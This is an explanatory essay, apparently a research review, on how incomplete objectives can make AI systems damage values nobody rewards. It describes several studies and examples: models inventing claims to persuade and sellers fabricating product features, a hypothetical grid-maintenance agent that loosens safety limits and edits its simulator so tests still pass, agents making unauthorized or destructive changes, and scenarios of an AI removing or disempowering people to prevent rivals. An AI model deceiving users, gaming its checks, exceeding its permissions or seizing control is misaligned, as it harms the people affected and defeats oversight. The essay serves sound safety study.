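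The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but two other results are consistent with it. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. And when the researchers trained open models on earlier successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points without any loss of persuasion. The models could therefore have been more truthful without losing influence.

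That slack depends on having true things to say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change in belief when it argued for the theory |
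|---|---|---|
| No requirement to be truthful | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points |

Truthfulness made little difference to the model's influence when it argued against the theories, but a large difference when it argued for them, because an honest advocate has little evidence to offer for a false theory.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the prosecutor before an AI juror in historical London trials. They gave each model a fixed list of evidence and rewarded it only for changing the juror's mind. With a sceptical juror, one model's average effect on the juror's belief rose from 49 to 86 percentage points, and its made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

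Penalizing misleading and coercive tactics cut their use by 57%, but the model's persuasiveness then improved by only 27%. When the model first learned from honest examples written by a stronger model, the tactics fell by 72% and persuasiveness improved by 31%. So the model had missed some good honest arguments, but part of the tradeoff seems to be real. Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognize made-up claims. The models became almost perfect at this but still used misleading tactics about as often as before, because the reward hadn't changed.

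In these experiments, a persuader with unused true arguments can gain influence without lying, and accuracy suffers mainly because nobody rewards it. Once those arguments run out, the persuader can gain more influence only by using falsehoods.

The conspiracy experiments also show why a company shouldn't treat users' trust as proof of honesty. In the version with a GPT-4o model that had almost no safeguards, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the model had argued into a conspiracy theory, before they learned they had been misled. It rose by 0.37 points among those the model had argued out of one. When the researchers later told the misled participants what had happened and had the model correct its claims, their belief in the theory fell below its original level.

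### One seller's lie, everyone's loss

The 2.2% calculation assumes that a dishonest seller damages only their own reputation. But buyers often can't tell sellers apart, so one seller's lie makes them warier of all sellers.

Suppose 100 sellers share a market and each earns 10 in a period. One of them gains 2 by deceiving customers, and the resulting suspicion costs every seller 0.1. The deceiver is 1.9 better off, while the other 99 lose 9.9 between them. If all 100 do the same, each gains 2 and loses 10, and ends up with 2 instead of 10. Trust in the market is like wildlife that anyone may hunt, because each seller gets the whole gain from using it up but bears only a hundredth of the sellers' loss and none of the customers' losses.

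Online writing may already have this problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, describes earlier experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also cites research that found people distrust text they think is AI-written when human and AI writing are mixed together. Amazon sells both, and buyers usually can't verify who wrote a book, so they may also suspect authors who have never used AI.

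It is also unfair that authors who admit to using AI lose trust they might have kept by hiding it. In the survey experiment *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), readers generally trusted AI-generated news articles as much as articles by people.

Surveys suggest that suspicion is common, although they don't show that AI caused it. According to *Only 27% Go On Gut Now* (Hex-ko, 2026), a marketing blog post, the research firm Gartner surveyed 1,539 Americans in October 2025 and found that 68% doubted whether content was authentic and only 27% relied on instinct alone to decide whether information was true. Labels could help people decide, but *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that on average only 24% of respondents in nine countries had seen a label for AI-made content in the past week. People who can't rely on trust have to check things for themselves, which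 takes attention they could have given to something else.

### Making honesty profitable again

Optimists can reply that markets have long dealt with dishonest strangers. Reviews, audits and guarantees raise the chance of being caught or the penalty for it, and in the repeated-dealing example a modest increase in either makes honesty the better strategy.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, 2026) tried this in a simulated market where language models wrote the product listings. Telling the models to be honest didn't work. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false. The simulated platform couldn't check the products and saw only complaints, including mistaken ones from satisfied buyers.

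Yang and colleagues designed a penalty with two features:

- It ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5%, so that honest sellers don't suffer for other people's mistakes.
- Above that level, the same excess of complaints costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as a seller with none, because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a flat one. Dishonest sellers lost reputation and therefore customers.

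But the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers followed each drop in a model's score with a note prompting it to reconsider what it had been doing. Unless the models had a lasting memory of the note, they started inventing features again once their scores recovered. With that memory, the share of false features fell by around 60 percentage points in the two least honest models and by 17 and 34 points in the others. The models were honest only as long as they connected lying with lost sales, and the repeated-dealing argument gives no reason to expect more than that.

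Buyers also have to respond to what they learn. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied services whose quality customers can't easily judge, as with many car repairs. AI sellers got away with widespread fraud even over repeated dealings, because AI buyers focused mostly on price. Giving the buyers a record of their own past dealings helped only a little.

Easily created identities are a particular problem with AI sellers, since a program can open another account in seconds. Gatta and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit that the seller forfeits for misconduct. In the repeated-dealing example with a 1% chance of detection, a deposit of more than 110 would make honesty more profitable than cheating. That is more than the seller would earn from all future honest work. Gatta and colleagues warn that large deposits also make honest business more expensive.

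Verification can also come from AI. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 people in which AI-generated credibility scores influenced judgments of political news more than likes and shares did. If the scores are accurate, they reward honest publishers. But a publisher who can fool the scoring system doesn't have to fool each reader, so the system needs regular checks by people who don't depend on it.

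## Whether omitted values can be ruined without competition

The persuasion experiments suggest that a value can be damaged merely because nobody rewards it. If omitted values in general can be lost this way, an incomplete objective could be dangerous even if all three optimistic replies are right about resources.

The original proof needs a shared budget because it depends on the robot having to lower one attribute to raise another. Marklund and colleagues rely instead on how rare good outcomes are.

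### Two kinds of ignorance

An outcome in the model is a complete course of events, with a true value between −1 and 1. Designers can't write down the value of every outcome, so they give the agent a proxy that contains only some of this information. The agent learns how the world works, then follows the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of knowing nothing about what people want:

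- *Contemporary value* is the most that people can expect from a plan chosen without any information about the world or their preferences. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there while life goes on around it. Contemporary value is therefore roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.
- *Primordial value* is the most that people can expect from a very capable agent whose objective has nothing to do with their preferences. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to suit it, and the result might look nothing like the world we know.

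The argument assumes that primordial value is close to zero and contemporary value is much higher. Suppose an agent could bring about any of 1,000 outcomes, which all use the same resources. Ten are worth 1 to people, the rest are worth nothing, and the world is heading for one of the ten. If the agent does nothing, the world reaches that good outcome. If it picks its own favourite for reasons unrelated to what people value, it has a 1% chance of choosing a good outcome, even though nothing in the example is scarce.

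A more realistic case is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to minimize power cuts while passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout, although the agent didn't need any electricity or money that was being used for safety. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

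### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a proxy must reveal about people's preferences if a capable agent is to reach a chosen safety threshold:

bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is *attainability*, the chance that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about. Designers don't know in advance how the world will turn out, so this is an average over the possibilities, and the theorem uses the most attainable outcome. *D* depends on the safety threshold *V* and a background value *b*, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

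*D* = *V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a background value of 0.01, *D* is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so people who express their preferences only through such choices need to make at least 2.3 million of them.

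A simplified version of the proof explains where the number comes from:

1. Sort all outcomes at random into a million lists. Only one list will turn out to be attainable, and the designers don't know which.
2. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score on that list. The proxy therefore has to rank a good outcome first on enough of the lists.
3. Each outcome's value is independent of the others, so information about one list is no help with the next.
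4. Each list needs about 2.3 bits on average, so a million lists need 2.3 million.

If one outcome in 100 is good, choosing a good one every time would take 6.6 bits per list. The figure is lower here because a threshold of 0.5 requires a good choice only half the time.

| Attainability | Background value | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 23 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2.3 million |
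| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 2.3 billion |

The requirement depends far more on how attainable outcomes are than on the background value. It roughly quadruples when the background value is made 10,000 times smaller, but increases 1,000 times when outcomes are made 1,000 times less attainable.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, because an outcome includes every future prompt, log and piece of data. That is far more than the 2.3 million bits, which look manageable because they would fit in about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The designers would also need millions or billions of alternatives in case their preferred outcomes proved unattainable.

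For the formula to require a terabyte per alternative, the background value would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion). That is possible if most outcomes are like random strings of data, almost all of which are meaningless. But the theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether an agent can attain it. In practice, the futures an agent can bring about probably resemble the present world much more than random strings do.

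### What similar outcomes have in common

The assumption that outcomes have independent values is also unrealistic. If it were true, knowing how much people value a future with a healthy reef would not help predict how much they value a future with the same reef and one more fish. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and different groups have independent values. The formula is the same except that *p* is now the chance that the agent can reach a group.

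They doubt that this makes the task manageable. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them, so *p* is still one in a million. But if a group contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one, and the requirement drops from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. Real outcomes are presumably between these two cases, but nobody has measured where.

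The theorems also cover only *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them. An objective can score actions instead, as when developers train a system to imitate people. This matters because doing nothing would have preserved contemporary value, but an objective that scores only outcomes can't directly reward doing nothing.

The agent in this model also has no tendency to leave things as they are. When two outcomes have the same score, it chooses between them using a fixed list that gives the present world no priority. In the recommender with two budgets, a robot that changed things only when it had a reason to did no harm. The new argument therefore no longer assumes a shared budget, but it does assume an agent without this tendency.

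If the argument's assumptions hold, none of the three optimistic replies answers it. Growth makes more outcomes attainable but doesn't make the objective more accurate. Separate budgets don't protect omitted values, because the agent isn't taking resources from anything. Abundance makes it easy to spare what people value, but the agent would still have to know what that is.

### Why a limited agent can do better

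Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with limited capabilities can improve on contemporary value, even if its proxy contains very little information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent balances its proxy score against a penalty for departing from a default way of choosing plans. Giving the score more weight increases the *optimization pressure*.

Suppose the default is to choose at random from 1,011 plans. A thousand are ordinary and worth 0.5, ten are helpful and worth 1, and one is disastrous and worth 0. The proxy correctly scores helpful plans (1) above ordinary ones (0) but gives the disastrous plan 1.2. The balance between score and penalty makes each plan's probability rise exponentially with its score. If we measure pressure so that each plan's weight is 10 to the power of pressure times score, the results are:

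| Pressure | Chance of a helpful plan | Chance of the disastrous plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 44% | 11% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | 0.09 |

A pressure of 2 is better than either extreme because there are ten helpful plans and only one disastrous one. But the theorem concerns expected value, and few people would accept an 11% chance of disaster in return for this improvement. The theorem also shows only that some suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist, not how to find them.

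Developers already limit optimization by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that this also limits how useful the system can be. They would like agents to keep learning what people want while working, partly by asking about outcomes the agents are unsure of. The theorems don't cover such agents because they assume that designers finalize the proxy before the agent learns about the world.

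### When the objective mentions everything

An objective can include every attribute people value but weigh them differently than people do. Cross and colleagues call this a *tradeoff proxy*. Their Theorem 6.1 assumes that the feasible set is bounded and that both the proxy and people's own value function are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Under these assumptions, for any level of value, some tradeoff proxy will lead a strong enough optimizer to that level or lower if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier is that bad.

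A proxy that rises with every attribute has its maximum on the frontier, so the agent can't end up anywhere worse than the worst frontier point. Cross and colleagues also show how to build a proxy that leads to any frontier point they choose. No feasible combination improves on that point in one attribute without losing something in another, so with two attributes they can draw a downward-sloping curve that touches the feasible set only at that point. They then design the proxy so that every combination on the curve has the same score and every feasible combination below it has a lower one.

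Their restaurant manager, whose budget has to cover both meals and customer satisfaction, can serve as an example with invented numbers. Suppose *m*² + *s*² can be at most 100, where *m* is meals and *s* is satisfaction, and the owners value *m* + *s*.

| Manager's proxy | Meals | Satisfaction | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* + *s* | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2*m* + *s* | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
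| 10*m* + *s* | 9.95 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| *m* + *s*²/40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the proxy doubles the weight on meals, the owners lose only about 5% of the best possible value. The proxy that eliminates satisfaction is more unusual because it assigns almost no value to the first small improvement in satisfaction. How bad that outcome is depends on what the owners value. If they valued meals multiplied by satisfaction, zero satisfaction would make the outcome worthless to them.

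This theorem still relies on tradeoffs. If meals and satisfaction had separate budgets that allowed up to 10 of each, the feasible set would be a square and its frontier would be the single point (10, 10). Every tradeoff proxy would lead there, so complete separation removes this danger. Growth doesn't remove it, because a richer restaurant's frontier can still include a point with no satisfaction. Abundance does help a great deal, because if keeping customers happy took a billionth of the budget, only a manager who placed almost no weight on their happiness would give it up.

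Cross and colleagues have two other results that don't require tradeoffs. They imagine an AI system controlling two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. The system gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash 1, so it will cause one if it is capable enough. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, such a system can pass any test that allows even one state to be rated differently. With 20 switches, there are more than a million settings, and a system could match people's ratings for 99.9999% of them and still aim for the worst one.

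The other result covers worlds that vary continuously. However small an error the designers allow, some proxy within that limit has a narrow spike in its score at the worst possible state. None of the optimistic replies helps in either case, because the system's objective ranks a disaster above everything else.

These theorems show that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues call their spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the danger, we would need to know which objectives training tends to produce, and they make no assumption about that in their model.

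### Damage along the way

An agent can also do damage while pursuing a modest goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box across a room. They write that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of its surroundings may cause major disruption elsewhere for "even a tiny advantage". They expect such side effects to be bad on average because the present state may already reflect what people want. The gap Marklund and colleagues describe between contemporary and primordial value depends on a similar idea.

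Giving the robot more time wouldn't save the vase, because a robot rewarded for speed would still take the shorter path. The vase could be said to compete with the robot for time, but only because going around it might take an extra second. Other side effects give the agent no advantage and may even take extra work.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one type of task, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and some models also comment on a related internal ticket without being asked. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs. Some requests were ambiguous, and the models should have asked a question first. On the clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorized change.

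The models didn't need to make unauthorized changes to complete the tasks. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm these changes did, and many may have been harmless.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, includes more destructive cases. In one, a user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if it runs twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the first file, though it could have recorded what it had already copied. On average, agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for.

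The 37% figure is weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the tasks until a weaker agent completed them and caused harm, then kept the 150 of 1,046 that scored best for quality. It is better evidence that stronger agents also cause harm on many of the same tasks.

Avoiding side effects may not require much sacrifice. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) penalized agents in simulated worlds for changing how well they could pursue one randomly generated goal. The agents still completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest extra computation. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer use the vase, so even an arbitrary second goal can give the robot a reason to be careful.

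Such penalties can also lead an agent to interfere with what others do. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state would resist all change, including change that people make. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and note that this could lead them to stop other agents from doing something irreversible. They therefore count only tasks that would still be achievable if the agent followed a default course, such as doing nothing. They prove that, in worlds without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere.

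Side effects can ruin a good even when it has its own budget, so separate budgets don't protect against them. Economic growth doesn't reliably protect against them either, because a larger economy can produce more harmful by-products, though a richer society can repair some of the damage. Abundance offers better protection because, when resources are plentiful, even slight concern for a good can justify a small precaution. But the agent has to notice the danger first, and the agent that emptied the file may not have recognized that as harm.

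### People as an obstacle

*Be Considerate* (2021) repeats Russell's example of a robot that goes to buy coffee and kills everyone standing between it and the counter. Those people are in the way by accident, but people can also obstruct an AI system on purpose, by switching it off or by building another with a different goal.

Soares thinks a superintelligent system might remove people even if it had no use for their energy, because of the risk of a rival. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that guarding people would take little energy compared with what their bodies use, even with several superintelligent guards per person.

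Whether guarding against people is worthwhile depends on how powerful the system already is. Suppose a system could gain at most a million units of value, and ignoring people would lose it 10,000 units on average because they might build a rival.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of guarding people | 3,000 | 2 |
| Cost of removing people | 1,000 | 1 |
| How much it must value people to guard them instead | More than 2,000 | More than 1 |

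An indifferent system removes people in both cases. The stronger system would spare them if it valued them at just over a millionth of everything it could gain, while the weaker system would have to value them at more than 0.2%. The weaker system might also fail and lose everything, so it might wait. Christiano guesses that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He adds that weak systems might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

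Growth doesn't protect people here, and it may make them more dangerous to the system by giving them more computers with which to build a rival. Separate budgets don't protect them either, because people can interfere with a system without using anything it needs. Abundance protects people only from a system that is strong enough to guard them easily and has at least a slight reason to do so.

A system could stop people from building a rival without killing them, for example by taking control of every chip factory and data centre. They would survive but lose much of their power to decide what happens next. A coral reef can't build a rival, so the system wouldn't have this reason to harm it. But the reef would lose its protection if the people defending it could no longer stop others from damaging it.
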